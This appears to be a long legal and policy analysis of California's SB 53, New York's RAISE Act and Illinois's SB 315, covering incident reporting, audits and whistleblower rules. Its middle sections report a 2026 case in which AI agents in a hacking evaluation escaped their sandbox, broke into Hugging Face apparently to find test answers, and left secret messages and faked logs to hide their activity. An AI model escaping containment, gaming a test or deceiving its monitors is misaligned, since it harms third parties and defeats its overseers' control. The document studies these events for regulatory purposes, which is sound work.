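The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning that the model might be able to facilitate serious cyberattacks.

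The Midas Project argued that this classification triggered a further requirement. According to Nolan, the framework called for models with high cyber risk to have special safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. Relying on OpenAI's own documents, the group alleged that the company had released the model without these safeguards, and so had failed to follow a framework that SB 53 made binding. Gallagher notes that the system card's introduction mentions "activating associated safeguards", but that OpenAI acknowledges on a later page that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

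OpenAI denied any violation and told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said it had clarified this in the system card. Relying on its tests and internal experts, OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

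Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes, but the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's clarification creates a legal difficulty. If the system card changed what the framework required, that was arguably a material modification, which gave OpenAI 30 days to publish the amended framework and a justification. If it changed nothing, the original wording still governed, and a court would have to interpret it. Courts usually interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would help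 it.

If OpenAI's reading was wrong, the good-faith exception might still protect its claim to have complied, since it disclosed its interpretation when it released the model, but the exception would not excuse releasing the model without the required safeguards.

None of this has reached a court. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any decision on the complaint since. Its formal investigation of OpenAI concerns a different event, the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The lawsuit that the state filed in November also concerns that attack, and the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges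 it endangered the public* (2026) describes it as a case about unfair business practices and public nuisance.

The same complaint would be harder to make today. In February, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant, but nothing in Nolan's account suggests that the company denied being bound by it. Since 28 May, OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 has been the Frontier Governance Framework. Someone who found that OpenAI had broken the Preparedness Framework now would first have to show that the newer document contained the same promise.

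## Reporting dangerous incidents to the state

Both final laws require every frontier developer, large or small, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. In California, reports go to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. In New York, they will go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Both laws define "critical safety incident" narrowly. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and a Cal OES official told legislators that the attack did not meet the definition.

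### What counts as a critical safety incident

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of event:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
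4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The amended RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate published it, has the same list.

The clause on weights covers a theft only if someone is hurt as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a laboratory's best model, neither law would require the laboratory to report the theft at the time, even though it could never get the weights back. If the thieves used the model a year later in an attack that injured someone, the theft would then become a critical safety incident, but the laboratory might never learn of the connection.

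An injury to one person is enough to meet the clause on weights or the one on loss of control, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. Financial loss counts only under the clause on catastrophic risk, and only once it passes $1 billion. An escaped model that caused $900 million in damage and hurt nobody would therefore fall outside all three clauses that depend on harm.

The catastrophe clause does not seem to cover a small harm from a risk that might foreseeably have grown into a disaster, because a risk of more than 50 casualties has hardly "materialised" when three people are hurt. A developer's critics could still argue for that looser reading.

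Only the clause on deception applies before anyone suffers harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer, but not one that deceives only a user, a customer or an outside tester. It also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is sensible because laboratories run such tests to find deceptive behaviour, and a duty to report every result might lead them to test less.

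The harder requirement is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Neither law gives a baseline for measuring the increase. The developer makes the first judgement, and if it decides the risk has not increased enough, the state may never learn about the event.

This definition fits poorly with its stated purpose. Legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that incident reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged in frontier models. That calls for early warnings, but most of the definition applies only after people have been hurt or a catastrophe has happened.

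### The broader definitions in the earlier bills

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed both used a wider term, "safety incident", and tied it to the risk of critical harm. Under SB 1047's enrolled text, an incident counted if it demonstrably increased that risk in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, or a critical failure of the controls on it. The RAISE Act as passed had nearly the same list and added any known case of critical harm.

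The intelligence service's theft of the model would probably have been reportable under both bills on the day the laboratory discovered it, even if no one had been injured. This assumes the model was capable enough for its loss to increase the risk of critical harm.

Under the wider definition, a nervous company might have reported every odd thing an agent did, because "demonstrably increases the risk" is a matter of degree. A small state office would then have had to sort through the reports. An injury is much easier to recognise than an increase in risk. Under the final laws, fewer cases require that vague judgement, but the clause on deception still depends on whether risk has increased.

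### The deadlines, with an example

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, counted from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 72 hours presumably run from whichever comes first, because the words about reasonable belief would have no effect if a developer could wait for its own formal determination.

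SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a Californian developer has more room to argue that it only suspected an incident one week and discovered it the next.

Both laws also require developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This report must go to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, which need not be the office that receives ordinary reports.

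Suppose that both laws apply and that on Monday 1 March 2027 an agent escapes its developer's control and disables equipment in a hospital, injuring a patient. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the developer's engineers learn that the agent is theirs and that it has hurt someone. It is still running in the hospital's network. The company's lawyers take until 9 March to conclude that this is a critical safety incident.

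| Duty | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tell an appropriate authority about the danger to life (both states) | Tuesday 2 March, 10 a.m. | Wednesday 3 March, 10 a.m. |
| Report to New York's office | Tuesday 2 March, 10 a.m. | Friday 5 March, 10 a.m. |
| Report to Cal OES, if the engineers made the discovery | Tuesday 2 March | Wednesday 17 March |
| Report to Cal OES, if the lawyers made it | Tuesday 9 March | Wednesday 24 March |

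The engineers' reading of the Californian deadline is safer. If a company told New York on 5 March that it reasonably believed an incident had occurred, it would struggle to persuade a Californian court that it only discovered the incident on 9 March.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If the engineers had found the agent in the hospital's network before it hurt anyone, this rule would not have required them to warn the hospital or the police, unless the agent had also deceived them in the way the definition describes. Most companies would surely warn them anyway, and other laws might require it.

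A report to either state can be short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the event was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. Neither law requires the developer to explain the cause or send its logs, and the developer may file an amended report if it learns more. These limited requirements make New York's 72-hour deadline easier to meet.

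### Summaries of the risks from internal use

Both laws require large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer may use a powerful model for months before selling it, for example to write code or run experiments, and a transparency report is due only when the developer deploys it. Without the summaries, neither the public nor the state would hear about the risks during that time.

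By default, developers file a summary every three months. In California, a developer can set another "reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing. In New York, it has to request a different schedule, and the office must agree. New York's office could therefore refuse to let a developer file once a year, while California would have to argue that a yearly schedule was unreasonable.

These summaries are the closest either law comes to warning the state about a model before its release. Their usefulness depends on what the developer chose to assess. If a company spent the quarter testing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, but never tested whether the model could escape the company's control, its summary would not cover escape. As with the frameworks, neither law sets a minimum amount of testing.

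### Who can read the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request government documents. New York has a matching exemption from its own public-records law. Cal OES must also limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 put the Attorney General in charge of incident reporting, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, the committee was describing a system run by Cal OES, the state's emergency management agency, though the Attorney General brings the lawsuits.

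Cal OES may pass incident reports on to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security. The clause that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries. New York's office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. It may weigh the risk to trade secrets but does not have to.

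| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
| Change to the quarterly schedule for summaries | Developer specifies a reasonable one | Office must agree |
| Documents the office may share | Incident reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Yearly public reporting begins | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

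The public will have to rely on the yearly reports, which may contain only anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents each office has reviewed. New York's office must also include any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because only a handful of companies have trained frontier models. If Cal OES reviewed a single incident in a year, almost any detail about it could identify the developer, so the office might publish little more than the incident count.

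Either state could also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule was at least substantially equivalent. That rule would not have to require reports to the state, so in California, Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports from a developer that chose the federal route. In New York, however, developers using the federal route must send the state a copy whenever they file with federal authorities, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

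### The attack on Hugging Face

The first serious test of the definition came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had lowered their usual safeguards to get an accurate result. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, already on the market, and a more capable unreleased model, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software that might be dangerous.

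They got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported on 9 September that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

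The direct damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking benchmarks, and reported no effect on other customer-facing models or data, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. None of the accounts mentions an injury.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

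No injuries are known, which rules out the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control. The attack resembled one kind of event in the definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the known damage was far below the definition's $1 billion threshold.

Whether OpenAI had lost control still matters, because the same question would decide a case in which someone was hurt. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected that description. In remarks in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argued that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, in a system working on a task OpenAI had given it. In her view, the models were pursuing a high score by means their makers had failed to rule out.

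Her point usefully corrects talk of rebellious machines, but it would be a weak legal defence. Neither law mentions a model's motives, and an agent that its developer can't contain seems to be out of control in the ordinary sense, whatever it is trying to do. However, neither law defines "loss of control". John Lindsay of OpenAI told a joint hearing of two California Assembly committees on 10 August that the phrase had technical and legal meanings. He said he could not definitively classify the attack in legal terms until the company finished its investigation, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

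Only the clause on deception leaves real room for argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation. Mission Local reports that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did this to hide from OpenAI, they were deceiving their developer to subvert its monitoring. If they faked the logs only to get a better score, the case for applying the clause is weaker.

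The law excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED also reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the test environment. OpenAI could reply that lowering a model's safeguards and asking it to find complex lines of attack invites it to get around security controls. But inviting a model to hack a target in a test is different from designing a test to see whether it will falsify its logs.

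OpenAI's better defence is that the deception did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Lindsay stressed that the company had run the test without the filters it uses in its products, and under conditions that did not represent normal use. But he also described the attack as evidence that AI could now carry out an entire cyberattack on its own. A model that can do that and also conceals its work from the people monitoring it seems more likely to cause a disaster than one that can't. A careful lawyer could defend either answer, and might well have advised OpenAI to file a report to be safe.

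Cal OES disagreed. Jonathan Snow, its deputy director for homeland security, testified at the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. In the remark Mission Local quoted, he did not say which part of the definition the attack failed to meet. He spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, when there was less public evidence of deception. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

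That is a fair description of the law, and few people would want a report of every ordinary data breach at a chatbot company. But it is a weaker reason for not telling the state about an attack that the company's own models carried out.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. KQED reports that the company told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Neither KQED nor Mission Local mentions a filing with Cal OES, but such a filing would be confidential, so its absence from their coverage is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't file one.

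If the attack had qualified on the facts OpenAI knew when it made its announcement, the company would have had until 5 August to report it in California. New York's deadline would have been 24 July if its law had been in force. If OpenAI discovered the altered logs only later, during the investigation, the reporting periods would have started then.

An earlier date is also possible. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The outside investigators looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Under New York's reasonable-belief test, what OpenAI's staff understood in May could matter a great deal.

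Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about the reporting duty, because the agents acted on their own and OpenAI's controls failed, and the bill listed both. The state would still have had to show that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but it would not also have had to prove deception.

### What the state has learned so far

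Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal where developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries. Members of the public can also report incidents there, so Hugging Face, as the victim, could probably have filed its own report. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The page does not give the number of reports received.

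Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53 before it passed, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Her larger complaint was that the definition left "gaping holes", because a cyberattack could be very serious without causing a billion dollars in damage.

According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the Attorney General's November complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted during his office's investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by then, according to International Business Times UK. If both numbers are right, more than 50 incidents had not been made public.

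No court has tested those allegations, and the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but the state received no reports from which to judge. Under the definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI had no clear duty to report any of them unless someone was hurt or a model deceived the company in a sufficiently dangerous way.

Anthropic's experience suggests that confidential reporting could also keep developers from learning of incidents that would prompt them to check their own tests. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, testified that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 logs of its tests. It found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Guru said an outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet,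 so the models had reached those systems without breaking out of a sandbox.

If OpenAI had told only Cal OES about the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic might not have known to look. Cal OES could have forwarded the report to other government bodies, but SB 53 does not provide for warning other developers. The first yearly report would have come months later, with the details removed. In this case, the warning came from public disclosure, which was largely OpenAI's choice, although Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

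Anthropic's three cases would not have been reportable either, because nobody was hurt and Guru described no deception of the company. She also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving non-frontier models.

### Proposals to widen the definition

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major laboratory to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

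OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defines these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls.

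The Next Web presents this as extending SB 53 to models still in training. For incident reports, the larger change would be to count conduct that could expose another company's secrets, even without an injury or a billion dollars in losses. The extension to training is a smaller change because the existing definition does not require a developer to have released the model, and the reporting form specifically covers internal use. A model that has not yet passed 10^26 operations might escape the law, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

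A reporting duty based on OpenAI's definition would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would also have covered a near miss, because the definition includes the word "could". But it would leave out an agent that escaped its sandbox and stayed inside OpenAI's own network, even though such an escape might be the best warning of a later attack. It might also leave out an agent that sabotaged a water system without touching any confidential information. The wording Engadget quotes requires companies to monitor for these incidents but not to report them, so legislators would have to add that duty.

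Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who worked on SB 1047, welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, and that it helped to hear it from OpenAI.

Guru suggested a different change at the hearing, asking whether the compute threshold for the whole law should be lowered because less capable models were also doing dangerous things. A lower threshold would extend the reporting rules to more models, but it would not have made the Hugging Face attack easier to report, because the problem there was the definition of an incident.

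OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that the changes might not pass in time. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that by the start of October Newsom had signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards on AI systems, but it does not describe either as changing SB 53's definition of an incident.

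## Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers

Frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports all depend on the developer's own account of what it did. To check that account, the bills proposed outside auditors with access to the company's records and job protection for employees who reported problems. Neither final law requires an audit. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up, while the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

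### When each bill lost its audit

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. That requirement ended with the veto.

SB 53 did not require audits when Wiener added the frontier rules in early July 2025. The Assembly's privacy committee added an audit requirement on 16 July, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that day. Large developers would have needed a yearly audit starting in 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in the amendments of 5 September, a week before the Assembly's final vote.

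New York dropped its audit requirement earlier, although accounts of the act disagree about this. The RAISE Act, as introduced in March 2025, required annual audits starting when the act took effect, or 90 days after a developer first qualified as large. The first amended Senate text, S6953-A, kept that clause. S6953-B, which both houses passed in June, does not require an audit. The text published by the New York State Senate keeps only a yearly review of the safety protocol by the developer itself.

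The confusion over the RAISE Act's audit requirement probably comes from people citing different versions of the bill. A coalition letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objects to the annual audits in section 1421(4). That section requires audits in S6953-A, but in S6953-B it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

California's legislative staff made a similar mistake about whistleblowers. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the RAISE Act protected employees and contractors, but its footnote links to an earlier version of the bill. The version that passed had no such protection. New York's legislators had dropped both the audit requirement and the whistleblower protection before the bill reached Hochul, so her rewrite removed neither.

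### What an auditor would have checked

The bills differed in the standard an auditor would apply. Under SB 1047 and the early RAISE drafts, the auditor would have checked compliance with the law's own safety duties. In New York, these duties included having "appropriate safeguards" and not deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the auditor would have had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

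SB 53's audit was more modest. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the auditor would assess whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine this.

An auditor who checked only compliance would have had to pass a promise to update a safety case "if deemed necessary". Asking auditors to judge clarity too would have been useful, because they could have reported that such a promise was too vague to check.

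A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, not whether its model is dangerous. Suppose a framework promises that two outside biologists will test every new model for four weeks. An auditor with no knowledge of biology could read the contracts and test records, and would report a breach if one biologist had worked for only three weeks. Someone evaluating the model would instead try to get it to help make a pathogen and see how far it went. A company could therefore pass the audit with a dangerous model if it had promised only weak tests and carried them out, or fail with a harmless model if it hadn't done all the testing it promised.

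The committee blurred this difference in its case for audits. It relied on the governor's working group, which had praised outside evaluation because thousands of people with varied backgrounds and no commercial ties to the developers could take part. Those are good reasons to let many researchers test a model, but weaker reasons for a yearly compliance audit by a single firm that the developer hires and pays.

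Under the version of New York's S6953-A published by the State Senate, the auditor had to list breaches and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The lead auditor had to sign the report, and the developer had to publish it with redactions. The original March text, also published by the Senate, would have required developers to send the Attorney General their total computing costs with each audit report. This would have helped the state check which companies the act covered, but the requirement was removed in the next version.

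### Who would have been qualified

The early drafts barely specified who could be an auditor. New York's draft required a third party who followed "best practices", but didn't define them or require any particular expertise. SB 1047 left the details to later state rules.

A compliance audit needs people who can examine records and question staff, as large accounting firms already do. It also needs people who understand AI testing well enough to notice that a log is incomplete or that the company ran a different test from the one it had promised. These experts are scarcer, and many have worked for the developers or hope to.

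Auditors also have a financial conflict of interest, because one who reports serious failures may lose the client next year. The July version of SB 53 would have created an opposing incentive by making auditors liable for civil penalties for their own violations.

### The arguments over removing audits

The main objection to independent audits was that nobody was ready to carry them out. People who commented on the working group's draft report in March 2025 said that the field was immature and lacked standards for evaluation, and that outsiders had difficulty getting access to models.

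This objection is stronger for model evaluations than for compliance audits. If nobody agrees on how to measure whether a model can help build a weapon, two competent evaluators may reach opposite conclusions. But competent auditors should agree on whether a company ran the tests it promised, provided the promise was clear.

The committee replied that the state could help create the market for AI auditors. Firms have little reason to train auditors while no company has to hire one, and a legal requirement with a distant start date would give them a reason, so the committee chose 2030. It also argued against waiting for a catastrophe before requiring audits, and compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams.

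The second objection was cost. In the letter that R Street published, the coalition called New York's audits a barrier to entry that would hurt new companies most. But the audits would have applied only to developers above the act's $100 million spending threshold, which few new companies would reach. For a company just over the threshold, a $1 million audit would have added less than 1% to what it had already spent. The coalition also warned that the bill might require approval before a release, but neither early draft did.

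Audits could also expose secrets, because the auditor needs the material that a company removes from its public documents. Under the July text of SB 53, developers would have had to give auditors everything necessary for the audit. Leaks are a risk when that material includes security weaknesses or a test of a model's knowledge of nerve agents. The bill would have limited the exposure by leaving the full report with the developer and giving the Attorney General only a high-level summary within 30 days.

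California's legislature did not have to settle these arguments by 2025. The immaturity of the auditing market was a good reason to delay the requirement, but not to remove it. A requirement starting in 2030 would have cost companies nothing for more than four years, and legislators could have amended it if the auditors had not emerged.

Without an audit requirement, SB 53 requires a large developer only to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to report the extent of their involvement. The developer decides whether to invite them and what they may examine. METR accepted limits of this kind when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. A statutory audit would have taken these decisions away from the developer, at least for the commitments in its framework.

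### Illinois brings audits back

Illinois revived the idea of independent audits in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act copies much of the California and New York laws and covers the same large frontier developers, but it also requires an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as having no counterpart in either state.

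The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must be independent of the company and check its compliance with the act's framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the act has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also mentions rules on the auditor's access and on keeping the results.

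Illinois legislators heard the same objection about a shortage of auditors. Representative Daniel Didech answered that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Amendments that addressed concerns from Anthropic and others clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should contain and how to protect proprietary information. Rewind 93.5 reports that lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, but the law firms say the later date applies only to the audits and some other duties.

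Didech's answer is convincing for a check on whether a company has followed its procedures. It would be less convincing if the law required an accounting firm to certify that a model was safe, which it does not appear to do. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This may overstate the benefit, because a process can work as intended and still miss a dangerous ability.

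The audits should still help California and New York, because the same few companies are subject to all three laws and most will probably use a single framework. If an Illinois auditor reported in 2028 that a company had skipped a promised test, California's Attorney General could use that report as the starting point for a case under SB 53.

### New York's proposal and two California bills

Gounardes, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, tried to restore audits before the act took effect. His bill S10373, which the New York State Senate (2026) published on 15 May, would require large frontier developers to hire a "third party verifier" each year. If it had become law during 2026, the requirement would have started on 31 January 2027, eleven months before Illinois's.

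The verifier would answer four questions:

- Did the developer follow its framework?
- Where is the framework too unclear to check?
- Were the redactions in its published documents lawful?
- Do its statements about catastrophic risk to the public or the government conflict with what the verifier found?

Asking the third question would add an outside check on redactions, which both final laws lack. Asking the fourth would help enforce the ban on misleading statements, because the verifier could compare what an executive said in an interview with the company's test results.

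Gounardes also addressed conflicts of interest between developers and verifiers. A developer could not make the verifier's fee depend on the result, and neither could have a financial stake in the other. From 2029, only state-accredited verifiers could do the work. They would need expertise in corporate compliance and AI safety, and New York's office could bar their employees from taking jobs at frontier developers for a time afterwards. The verifier would publish a summary of its report, and the state could inspect the full version.

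California lawmakers have taken up the shortage of auditors in separate bills. According to the privacy committee's July 2025 analysis, AB 1405, by committee chair Bauer-Kahan, was one of several auditing proposals that had faced the objection that the market was immature. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began the same year as a scheme for state-approved private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. Neither 2025 text would have required a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

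| Text | Audits start | What the auditor checks | Who may do it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 2026 | Compliance with the bill's safety duties | Independent auditor, under state rules | Public, with redactions; Attorney General in full on request |
| RAISE Act drafts (dropped by June 2025) | When the act took effect | Compliance with the act's safety duties, and internal controls | Any third party following best practices | Public, with redactions; state on request |
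| SB 53, July 2025 (dropped in September) | 2030 | Whether the developer's protocol is clear and the developer followed it | Independent third party | Attorney General, in summary |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | 2028 | Compliance with the act's framework requirements | Independent third party that meets rules on competence and conflicts | Published under the act's rules |
| New York S10373 (as introduced) | 2027 | Framework compliance and clarity, redactions, public statements | Third party with no financial stake, accredited from 2029 | Public, in summary; state in full on request |

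### Which employees SB 53 protects

An annual audit of a developer's records can miss things that employees may know, such as that a manager recently cancelled a test or that the records are wrong. SB 53 therefore added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code. These apply to frontier developers of any size, while the framework duties apply only to large ones.

The law protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for a protected report, or use a policy or contract, including a confidentiality agreement, to stop them from making one.

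A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. This standard is harder to meet than the one in the July 2025 version, which required only that the activities pose a catastrophic risk. She can also report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, such as a false statement or a failure to follow the framework, without showing any danger. In both cases she needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so the law protects her even if she turns out to be wrong.

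SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or Cal OES, even though Cal OES runs a portal that accepts incident reports from the public. An employee who used that portal would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

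Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. To use it, an employee need only believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but must withhold each report from anyone accused in it.

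Anonymity may offer little protection in a small team. If only three people knew that a weapons test had failed, their manager could probably guess who had reported it, so the ban on retaliation matters more than the anonymous form.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher a week after she writes to the Attorney General. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

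Starting on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, combined information about employees' reports every year. This will be the state's first regular account of how much employees use the law, though, like Cal OES's report on incidents, it may contain little more than a count.

### A contractor and an engineer outside the safety team

SB 53 does not protect contractors who blow the whistle, because legislators removed them from the bill in the September amendments. The committee's staff pointed out that this left out both auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester at an outside firm might find that a laboratory's model will help with a cyberattack, and then see the laboratory publicly report the opposite. SB 53 would not protect her if she disclosed this, even though she knows as much about the problem as anyone.

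The July text would have barred developers from using contracts to stop such a firm or its employees from going to the authorities. Without that rule, the tester may still have some protection against her own employer under the general law, since a false report would be illegal. But SB 53's whistleblower rules don't stop the laboratory from ending the firm's contract, which gives a firm that depends on a few large clients a reason to keep quiet.

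Suppose an engineer employed by the laboratory to maintain its computers notices that agents have been deleting their own activity logs. Assessing dangerous incidents is not his job, so he is probably not a covered employee. If his manager asks him to help investigate, he could argue that he has become one.

California's general whistleblower law fills part of this gap. It protects any employee who reports what he reasonably believes to be a breach of the law, and SB 53 extends that protection by making more conduct illegal. If the company promises in its framework to investigate missing logs and then ignores them, the engineer can report a violation. But if the framework doesn't mention logs, the company may have broken no law, however dangerous its agents are, and the engineer would have little protection.

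The working group noted that many whistleblower rules cover only illegal acts, although a company can create a serious risk without breaking any law. That gap is the reason for a special law. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that existing law was enough, that one industry should not have its own rules, and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. The last point is fair, but a requirement of reasonable cause already excludes reports based only on a hunch. If disagreement is common, a company also has more reason to hear from engineers who have seen the evidence directly.

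SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers who were employees, whatever their role, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. They could have reported concerns to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner.

### New York and Illinois

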